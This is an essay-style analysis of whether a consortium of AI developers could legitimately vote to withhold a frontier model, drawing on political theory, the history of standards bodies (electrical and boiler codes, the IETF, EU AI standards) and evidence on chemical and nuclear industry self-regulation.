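Alder and Birch could put p at 2% and Cedar at 0.1% even if all three agree that an immediate release has a 2% chance of leading to the attack. If hospitals will have repaired their software within six months, and nobody else offers a comparable model before then, the delay removes the whole risk and p is 2%. But the vote does not bind developers outside the group. If Cedar expects an outsider to publish a similar model within a month, it may think the delay would remove only a twentieth of the risk, making p 0.1%. The outsider's model would also supply most of the missing benefit, so waiting would cost about one month's benefit, or $0.5 billion, which is still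 more than the $0.3 billion of expected harm the delay would prevent.

The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $300 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $6 billion. People who insure their homes pay more than their expected loss, and a society might reasonably do the same to avoid a catastrophe. In that case the delay would be worthwhile at a somewhat lower p.

### Why results cannot settle the matter

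If the six months pass and nobody attacks a hospital, Alder and Birch will conclude that the delay worked, and Cedar will conclude that there was nothing to prevent. Both conclusions fit the facts, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Cedar had released the model. Even if p was 2%, 98 out of 100 such delays would prevent nothing, and the two that prevented an attack would look just like the others.

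The companies would not learn much from releasing the model either. If 2% of such releases led to an attack, they would need about 150 releases for a 95% chance of seeing one, and no two frontier models are alike enough to count as repetitions of the same experiment. Indirect evidence can come from testing whether the model breaks into typical hospital systems and surveying how many hospitals installed the repairs. This narrows the range for p, but probably not enough to tell 0.5% from 2%, and the verdict depends on that difference.

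Better evidence about p would not settle H or B. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 2%. Someone who counts only repair bills and lost revenue might put H at $100 billion instead of $300 billion. The delay would then prevent $2 billion of expected harm at a cost of $3 billion, so the model should be released. Someone else might keep H at $300 billion but think the companies have undervalued the patients who will die waiting for a drug, and so put B at $1.5 billion a month. The delay would then cost $9 billion and prevent $6 billion of expected harm, so the model should again be released. Experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much money a life is worth, and perhaps about whether a death the companies could have prevented by waiting counts for more than one they could have prevented by releasing the model.

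The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. An attack would harm patients already in hospital, while the delay harms people who need a drug that does not exist yet, and the two groups may live in different countries. Adding up their gains and losses assumes that one group's benefit can make up for the other's loss. That assumption is questionable if, as Scharpf holds, output legitimacy presupposes a community, just as input legitimacy does. Without a community, he argues, it is unclear whose common interest the decision should serve. Somebody has to decide whose losses count, and how much, before anyone can say whether the results were good. If the companies decide that, they set the standard by which the public is to judge them.

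### A standard for bodies without an electorate

The philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, tried to show how bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) could legitimately make decisions that affect the whole world, which Scharpf's demand for a community might seem to rule out. They see no prospect of a world democracy, because there is no world public that debates common questions and no structure through which it could decide them. They also don't require an institution to be fully just before it has a right to rule, because people disagree about what justice requires and progress towards it needs working institutions.

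They use "a right to rule" to mean more than permission to issue rules. If an institution has this right, other people have a reason to comply with its decisions, or at least not to interfere, even when they disagree with a particular decision. When companies withhold a model, non-interference is what matters, because the public has nothing to obey. An engineer at Cedar who thinks the vote was a mistake might be able to leak the model's weights, or a legislator might be able to introduce a bill to force its release. A legitimate vote would in itself give them a reason to hold back, whereas if the vote was illegitimate, they would only need to consider whether a six-month delay is a good idea.

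Buchanan and Keohane propose three substantive criteria for legitimacy. In their view, an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them.

Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. The vote to withhold the model probably meets this criterion. A patient who dies before the drug arrives has suffered a terrible loss, but Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources to fulfil it. Cedar's ability to speed up the research does not by itself show that it owes the patient the model. A consortium that kept approving models that attackers used to shut down hospitals would have more trouble meeting the criterion.

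Comparative benefit is harder to establish. An institution's claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better with reasonable transition costs, so the vote must do more than beat an immediate release to everyone. Suppose Cedar could give the model only to approved drug researchers and hospital security teams for six months. Suppose also that this would cut the lost benefit from $3 billion to $1 billion and still have a 1.5% chance of preventing the attack. The expected harm prevented would be $4.5 billion and the net gain $3.5 billion, compared with a net gain of $3 billion for withholding the model completely. One such mistake is forgivable, but if the companies kept choosing complete bans when a limited release would do better, Buchanan and Keohane would suspect incompetence or a lack of commitment to the stated purpose.

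Institutional integrity requires an institution's conduct to match its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A consortium would do the equivalent if it blocked Cedar's model and then approved one of Alder's that had done just as badly on the same test. A single vote cannot reveal such a pattern, so a new consortium has no record by which to judge its integrity.

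Outsiders usually lack the information to check any of this, so Buchanan and Keohane also require an institution to give them what they need to judge it and to challenge its goals, its standards and even the choice of who may hold it to account. If it persistently refuses, they presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. Alder and Birch can fairly withhold some details, since a full account of how the model breaks into hospitals would help attackers. That doesn't justify withholding the vote count, their reasons, or the values they assumed for p, H and B. The six-month limit counts in their favour, because they will have to defend the ban again to extend it.

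Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states consent to it and go on consenting, a further condition that the vote clearly fails. They do not think such consent is sufficient, partly because a weak state has little choice but to join a body like the WTO, and partly because democracies tend to neglect foreigners. An institution can also fall short on one or two of their substantive criteria and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to correct itself. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that have neither a strong government nor a democratic public. Still, the standard was meant for institutions that states design, and a consortium that companies set up among themselves starts without the consent that the WTO can at least claim.

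### Does knowing best give a right to decide?

Many people would reply that the companies understand the models and the public does not. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), the leading developers often know more than their customers about how to evaluate a model, how its abilities grow with scale and which signs point to a catastrophe, and they can act before a dangerous capability spreads. The paper also describes a risk of "authority without consequence". Alder and Birch would indeed suffer little of the harm if a hospital were attacked or a drug came too late.

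In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people are entitled to power over others because they know more. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. But he argues that expertise can justify power over others only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

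The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's appeal to what is generally acceptable comes close to a circular defence of democracy. The charge has some force, because a lot depends on whose objections count, and Estlund deliberately leaves the list of exclusions open. He rules out the crazy and the vicious, but nobody would exclude a hospital that distrusts two companies voting on their competitor's product.

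The political philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, grants that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to rule, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. Even if he is right, this only rules people out, so it could keep an ignorant electorate from deciding about Cedar's model without giving Alder and Birch the right to decide.

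Good results also matter in Estlund's theory. He points out that if only fairness mattered, we could replace elections with a coin flip. He compares democracy to trial by jury, where a verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to be right more often than chance. A consortium could try to claim the same for its votes, but it would have to show that they tend to be right, which is difficult when no one can observe what would have happened had it decided differently. Its members would also be voting on their competitors' models, whereas courts do not let a defendant's business rivals sit on the jury.

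Estlund also describes how authority can arise without actual consent, which is probably the companies' best argument. He suggests that if it would be wrong for you to refuse someone's authority, your refusal does not count, and you are as obligated as if you had agreed. His example is someone who has often helped you and now badly needs your help, under his direction, to clean out his garage. Similarly, if a dangerous model is about to come out and only the developers can judge it in time, it might be wrong for a hospital to reject every arrangement for holding the model back. That would not mean the hospital has to accept this one, in which two competitors of the model's developer decide, if the companies could easily have added independent voting members.

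According to Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016), the strongest argument for obeying experts is that if someone judges a matter more reliably than we do, we will do the right thing more often by following their directions than by relying on our own judgement. But this works only if we can identify the expert more easily than we can solve the original problem. In the vote on Cedar's model, the experts split two to one. A hospital director who wants to defer to expertise has to decide whether Alder and Birch or Cedar has the better estimate of p, knowing that all three have money at stake, and that may be no easier than judging the model.

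The companies' knowledge also covers only part of the question. They probably know best what the model can do, which is part of p, but hospital technicians know better than the companies how quickly hospital systems will get the repairs. Engineers have no special insight into H and B, which depend on how to weigh a patient in intensive care today against one who needs a new drug next year.

Even a perfect expert might do worse than a less expert body with more options, because a second-best choice from a good set can beat the best choice from a poor one. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* makes this point against rule by experts. The three companies can release Cedar's model, restrict it or withhold it. A government could also order hospitals to repair their software within a month, pay for the work, and stop the outside developer from publishing a similar model. With those measures,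 even officials who judged the model less well than Alder and Birch might get the drug research started sooner and leave the hospitals safer.

Experts can still take part in the decision. Viehoff distinguishes a duty to obey people because they are experts from a reason to appoint experts to an office whose authority does not come from their expertise. A public body could give Cedar's engineers a seat or a vote because of what they know. Other people would then have a reason to respect the body's decision because of the office, without first having to work out which engineer was right.

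## What rules of procedure do private standards bodies follow, and do they work?

Engineers from competing companies have long written rules that other people follow, such as how to equip a boiler or which pipe may carry electrical wiring through a wall. Standards bodies have developed procedures to stop one company from using these rules against its competitors. The procedures are an attempt at throughput legitimacy, and a consortium of AI developers looking for a respectable precedent would probably start with them.

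### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes the National Electrical Code. Publication alone does not make the Code binding, but a lawyer in a dispute over it told the US Supreme Court that most states had enacted it "line by line".

Businesses have commercial reasons to follow the National Electrical Code even where no legislature has adopted it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court noted that private laboratories normally would not certify an electrical product that did not meet the Code, many insurers would not cover a building that departed from it, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not use products outside it.

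Governments also spread private standards through what they buy and how they regulate. *OMB Circular A-119*, an instruction from the White House Office of Management and Budget revised in 2016, tells US federal agencies to rely on private consensus standards where they can and to minimize standards written only for the government. The World Trade Organization (WTO) obliges governments to base technical regulations on international standards. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) point out in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that governments still have some freedom over which standard they choose and how they use it.

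The European Union links private standards to law most explicitly. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission requests a standard, and a private body writes it. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following this "harmonised standard" complies with the requirements it covers.

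The standards of SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would also be voluntary. Even if the membership terms did not make them binding, the standards could keep a model off the market if insurers, cloud providers or government purchasers required compliance.

### The rules on paper

In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for writing international standards. Weiss (2016) stresses that under this decision a standard counts as international because of how a body developed it, whatever the body calls itself. Each principle addresses a different way in which a standard can go wrong:

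- Transparency means publishing plans and drafts early enough for outsiders to comment, so that they don't first hear of a standard when it is finished.
- Openness lets interested parties from all WTO members take part, which stops a few countries from writing the rules for the others.
- Impartiality and consensus are meant to prevent a body from favouring one supplier or region.
- Effectiveness and relevance require a standard to respond to a real need, so that it does not freeze an old technology in place or distort competition.
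- Coherence asks bodies not to duplicate or contradict one another's work. Otherwise a company could choose whichever standard suited it.
- The development dimension asks bodies to help poorer countries participate, since an open door is of little use to those who cannot afford the trip.

The United States has a similar list. Circular A-119 sets the conditions a private body must meet for its work to count as a voluntary consensus standard. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, has its own Essential Requirements, and ANSI (2026) has kept the 2025 edition in effect unchanged. The two documents differ in wording but share five main requirements.

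| Requirement | What the body must do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Admit anyone with a direct and material interest, without undue financial barriers | A closed group writes rules for its competitors |
| Balance of interests | Keep any one kind of participant from dominating | An industry outvotes its customers |
| Due process | Give notice, time to study drafts and access to other people's objections | Insiders push a decision through by surprise |
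| Consensus | Seek general agreement, short of unanimity, and consider every objection | A bare majority overrides the rest, or one member blocks everything |
| Appeals | Let people challenge a decision before someone impartial | The committee judges complaints about itself |

ANSI's customary test of balance for safety standards is that no single category of interest, such as manufacturers, should make up more than a third of the group that decides. Its due process rules give interested parties a right to state a position with reasons, to have it considered and to appeal, but do not guarantee that the position will be adopted (ANSI, 2025).

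US companies also have a legal motive to follow these rules. Under a 2004 statute, courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying standards organisation's agreements before condemning them under antitrust law. AMTSO, an association concerned with testing anti-malware software, tried to use this protection when the testing company NSS Labs sued it (Contreras, 2019). The Justice Department objected that the statute covers only organisations with openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus, and that it was still a disputed question of fact whether AMTSO had them. SAFA would be in a similar position, as a group of software makers setting the terms on which others test their software.

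### Deciding without a vote

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic technical standards, has no formal membership. People take part as individuals, even if their employers pay for their time. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. A chair judges whether the group has reached consensus, sometimes by asking the people in the room to hum for or against a proposal, and then checks the result on an open mailing list.

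Pete Resnick's 2014 memo *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* describes the hum as a way to find out whether there are objections to discuss. A group has rough consensus once it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. On this view, five people with a sound, unanswered objection can hold up a proposal that a hundred others support. A proposal can also go ahead even if a hundred people turn up to oppose it without giving a technical reason.

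The chair of an IETF working group has a lot of power, though participants can challenge the chair's decisions through several levels of appeal. The IETF can tolerate this partly because nobody has to adopt its standards. Engineers build software to a proposed standard, see whether it works, and can ignore the standard if it doesn't. Members of an AI consortium with binding votes could not ignore its decisions in the same way.

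### How a steel company packed a meeting

In 1980 the National Electrical Code allowed steel conduit, the pipe that carries wiring through buildings, and nearly all conduit was steel. A competitor had begun to sell plastic conduit, which it said was cheaper to install, more flexible and less prone to short circuits, and it proposed adding plastic to the next edition. A professional panel of the association that publishes the code approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

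Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. They recruited 230 people and paid over $100,000 for memberships, registration and expenses. Allied alone brought in 155, including the wife of a national sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. Few recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, only 164 of the 394 opposing votes came from other members.

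The plastic manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them, and let the result stand. The manufacturer then sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law triples. The case reached the US Supreme Court over whether Allied was immune because it had been trying to influence future legislation. The Court ruled that Allied was not immune. It declined to treat the association as a legislature, even though legislatures routinely copied the Code, because no government had given the association official authority and some of the people deciding had a financial interest in restricting trade. The Court also ruled that obeying the association's rules did not protect Allied, because the rules had failed to keep those interests from biasing the outcome.

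The scheme was possible because anyone could join and vote. A stricter definition of consensus would have blocked it, since a 394 to 390 vote is not general agreement, and an IETF chair could have disregarded 230 people who had nothing to say. There was, however, some scientific basis for the fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. A developer voting to withhold a competitor's model could easily have a sincere worry that is also good for its business, and an outsider would struggle to tell how much each motive contributed.

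### How a competitor interpreted the boiler code

The second failure took far fewer people to cause. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had over 90,000 members and published safety codes that many governments wrote into law. Its boiler code covered the device that shuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water. McDonnell & Miller was a major maker of these devices. A small company, Hydrolevel, started selling a different kind and won over one of McDonnell & Miller's customers.

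A McDonnell & Miller vice-president named James was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) sets out what followed:

1. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin. Counsel told the US Supreme Court that they planned the scheme over a hotel dinner.
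2. McDonnell & Miller wrote to ASME asking whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's satisfied the code. James had helped to draft the letter.
3. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman, and he prepared an "unofficial response" which in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe.
4. The reply went out on ASME stationery over the signature of a full-time employee.
5. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel.

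Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but customers remained wary even after the committee replied. When James's role became public, Hydrolevel sued, and the Supreme Court held ASME liable even though the society had not approved the scheme. The Court reasoned that ASME had lent these men its reputation and was best placed to prevent them from abusing it. If ASME were liable only for schemes it had endorsed, it would have a reason to learn as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing.

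The abuse in this case came after ASME had written the boiler code, when two people decided what the code meant for one product. Nobody changed the code's text, so even perfect drafting rules would not have helped.

Lawsuits show the failures and leave out the many standards that nobody contests, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often the procedures fail. They do show who gets a remedy, since in both a manufacturer sued over its own lost sales. Homeowners who had paid more for steel conduit were not parties, and neither were the people a toxic fire might have harmed if the plastic had been approved.

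### Who prevails when nobody cheats

Even proper procedures can favour some participants. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied this in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), using surveys of American and European companies. The book covers product standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the financial reporting rules of the International Accounting Standards Board.

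American companies had plenty of money and expertise but tended to have less influence than European ones over product standards. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how standard-setting is organised within each country. In most European countries a single national body collects companies' views and takes an agreed position to the international committee, while the United States has hundreds of competing standards bodies. European companies therefore heard about proposals earlier, when they were still easy to change. In financial reporting the Americans had the advantage, because American accounting had a single dominant standard-setter and much of continental Europe was less well organised.

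The surveys relied on companies' own reports of their influence, but wealth or technical skill alone can't easily explain the reversal between the two fields. If the explanation is right, an open invitation to comment on a consortium's draft would mainly help people who already belong to an organisation that can read it in time. The developers would know of every proposal from the start because they would be writing it. Patients waiting for a drug that does not exist yet would be among the people least able to comment.

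### The European committee on AI standards

Europe is trying to write AI standards under unusually elaborate procedures. According to Euronews (2025), CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations built on 34 national standards bodies, are responsible for the standards, which support the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries attended the committee's May 2025 meeting, alongside over 1,000 specialists from national committees that follow its work.

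It is difficult to find out whom the committee's experts represent. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it has no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, participants who pass on information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent. In a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that brought the complaint, maintains that a few large companies dominate. Both could be true, since a headcount does not measure influence. The group also wants consultants to disclose which clients they work for.

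The European Commission rejected the group's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, so the committee would lose expertise it needs. To offset industry's resources, the EU pays four organisations to take part in standards work of all kinds. Of these, the consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000.

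The public has a stronger right to read finished standards than to watch them being drafted. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups challenged the Commission's refusal to give them free copies of toy-safety standards. The EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering a standard only once the Official Journal refers to it. Drafts, agendas and minutes stay confidential, partly because CEN and CENELEC have a commercial interest in them, although citizens can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

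The process has also been slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI quality consortium, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the need for consensus in such a large and varied committee, and requirements in the law that no existing standard covered.

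In October 2025 the two organisations took shortcuts. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for comment (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If a public enquiry went well, they would skip the final formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. Smith reports heated disputes among the experts over working methods and participation rules. Even so, in May 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were missing. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Official Journal cited the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. That was 41 months after the request, and the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier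 models.

Public supervision made some difference. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. A year later, under questioning from the Ombudsman, it stressed its duty to monitor them in detail. It had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found gaps, and it refused to accept an existing international standard on AI management because that standard's concept of risk differed from the AI Act's. In November, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press for more transparency. A consortium without a public mandate would have no body like the Commission to send back its drafts.

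### What a consortium would have to change

If SAFA launched without Meta and many makers of open models, as planned, it would immediately fail the test of openness. If it admitted everyone, any of these companies could easily pay for a few hundred memberships to win a vote, as the steel industry did. It would be safer to let anyone speak but limit who decides.

A balanced membership would be more expensive. Under ANSI's one-third measure, three developers would need at least six other members, perhaps from hospitals, software security, insurance and patients' groups. Those members would need their own money and technical staff to influence decisions. Developers could withdraw any funding they provided, so the money would have to come from elsewhere or be guaranteed for years ahead.

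Due process is harder to provide for frontier model releases than for conduit, because some of the evidence has to stay secret. Walls & Ceilings quotes Circular A-119 as requiring "full access to the views and objections of other participants". A consortium could meet that requirement within a small group of vetted outsiders, but the public would have to rely on their word.

Conflicts of interest are most serious when a committee decides by consensus. The Commission's argument for keeping AI companies on the committee is reasonable for a quality management standard, which they will all have to apply, but it does not justify letting them vote on one another's products. Competitors could give evidence about a model, answer questions and leave before the committee decides. When the fire association's board heard an appeal, it considered only whether anyone had broken a rule. A consortium's appeals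 panel would need the power to overturn a decision that followed the rules but defeated their purpose, and its members could not be employees of the companies involved.

### Ruling on a single product

Even a consortium that did all this would be using procedures designed for decisions that can be revised. The Electrical Code comes out in a new edition every three years, which gives its standards body a regular chance to correct it, and the 1984 edition allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys. CEN and CENELEC could likewise defer comments on a standard because there will be a next version. A company cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights, so an appeal against publishing them is useful only if the panel hears it before the release. An appeal against withholding a model can wait a little longer because the group can still release it, though a later release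 cannot make up for the lost time.

Standards procedures are also slow. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average and that the Commission hopes to reduce this to four. A frontier model would be obsolete well before then, so requiring the full procedure for each release would effectively mean withholding every model.

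A standard also applies to many similar products, often including those of the companies that wrote it, so a manufacturer that backs an unreasonably strict rule may have to follow it too. When a group rules on one model, every member knows whose model it is, and only its developer is bound by the decision. Such a ruling is more like the letter about Hydrolevel's device than the boiler code, and ASME's safeguards were weakest at the step that produced the letter.

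The group could keep some of the benefit by writing its tests and thresholds slowly, with all the participation that ANSI or the WTO would want, before anyone knows whose model will fail them. People with no stake in the result could then apply them to a particular model within days. This would work reasonably well for foreseen dangers. But a frontier model may have an ability that nobody has written a test for, and the group would then have to make the rule and apply it at the same time, knowing which company it would hurt.

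## How well have industries and professions policed themselves?

A test written before anyone knows whose model will fail it is of little use if the company that fails can launch anyway. A developer consortium would have to make its own members comply, including the ones that fund it. Several industries and professions have tried to police their own members, and their results depended heavily on how the rules were enforced.

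### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

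Responsible Care had six codes with over 100 management practices, but none set a limit on emissions. Each company chose its own targets. It could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. It assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did so in the first decade.

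King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme had worked. This was possible because US factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then calculated how much more or less each plant emitted than expected for its size and type of product.

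Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between companies. That was largely because the method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. But King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully have advertised great progress even if its programme had caused none of it.

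Companies chose whether to join, which makes the comparison difficult. If the ones that joined were those that found it hardest to cut pollution, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being measured. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey makes it worthwhile for Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana joins too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme is closer to an experiment, as long as what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution elsewhere.

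In the published version, which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining set a plant back nearly four years. The earlier version used fewer plants and mostly measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction, and only some of its calculations showed an increase, of 7 to 9%. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that membership made plants cleaner on average.

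King and Lenox suggest how membership could make a company behave worse. If outsiders cannot tell which members are making an effort, all of them benefit from the programme's reputation, and a company under pressure can join and then reduce its own efforts. An AI company could use SAFA membership in the same way.

The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the figure was only 0.66 per 100 plants, though even that implies savings of $180 million a year. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that is right, AI developers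 would be more willing to follow common rules that guard against dangers to themselves, such as the theft of a model's weights, than rules that protect strangers.

When Lenox presented further research in 2002, an industry representative replied that the programme had changed, citing a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible change in emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant change in accidents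 at 1,136 plants. Perhaps the auditors were checking whether a company had a system for managing pollution, which it could have without polluting any less.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of the best-known account of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, echoes a utility's chief executive, who told his peers that each company with a reactor licence was "a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain that he had good reason to think so, because electricity can come from other sources and the public could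 decide to give up nuclear power after another accident. As Reddy describes in an essay on insurance for AI, the Price-Anderson Act also requires every operator to contribute if the costs of a major accident at someone else's reactor exceed the private insurance.

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and described its inspections. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who came for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. INPO discouraged box-ticking and looked at how people worked, including how operators handled a simulated emergency.

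The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded every plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5, which no plant had received since the late 1980s, meant a shutdown. One executive told Rees that seeing the rankings "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method management by embarrassment.

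The utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure their plants through a mutual company, which could see their INPO grades and charged lower premiums for better ones. No utility had left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably put its cover at risk.

INPO has no legal authority over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has that authority, and INPO informs it of any serious problems it finds at a plant. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting such problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. More inspections, letters and meetings failed to satisfy the inspectors, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel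 convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The industry remembers this as proof of INPO's power, though the NRC had already closed the plant by then.

The US nuclear power industry's record since 1979 is good. The country has had no major nuclear accident since then, and Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned outages became rarer, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. American reactors ran at less than half their capacity in the early 1970s and at almost 91% in 2010.

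It is much harder to say how far INPO was responsible. Over the same decades, the NRC changed its own oversight, larger companies took over many plants, and new pricing schemes rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. All the utilities joined INPO, so unlike in the chemical industry, there were no non-members to compare them with. INPO's demands were also often in its members' financial interest. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. By contrast, an AI company that delays a model for safety reasons usually loses revenue.

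### What INPO's secrecy cost

INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the language tactful and restrained, because chief executives were nervous about what might become public. INPO then sent each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who later led INPO, said this made discussions more candid. The argument for secrecy is fairly good, because a company will probably reveal more to an inspector who does not publish.

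This candour left the public less informed. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's inspections in place of its own. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. People living near the plants might not have known about problems that the utilities knew about. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already issued a warning.

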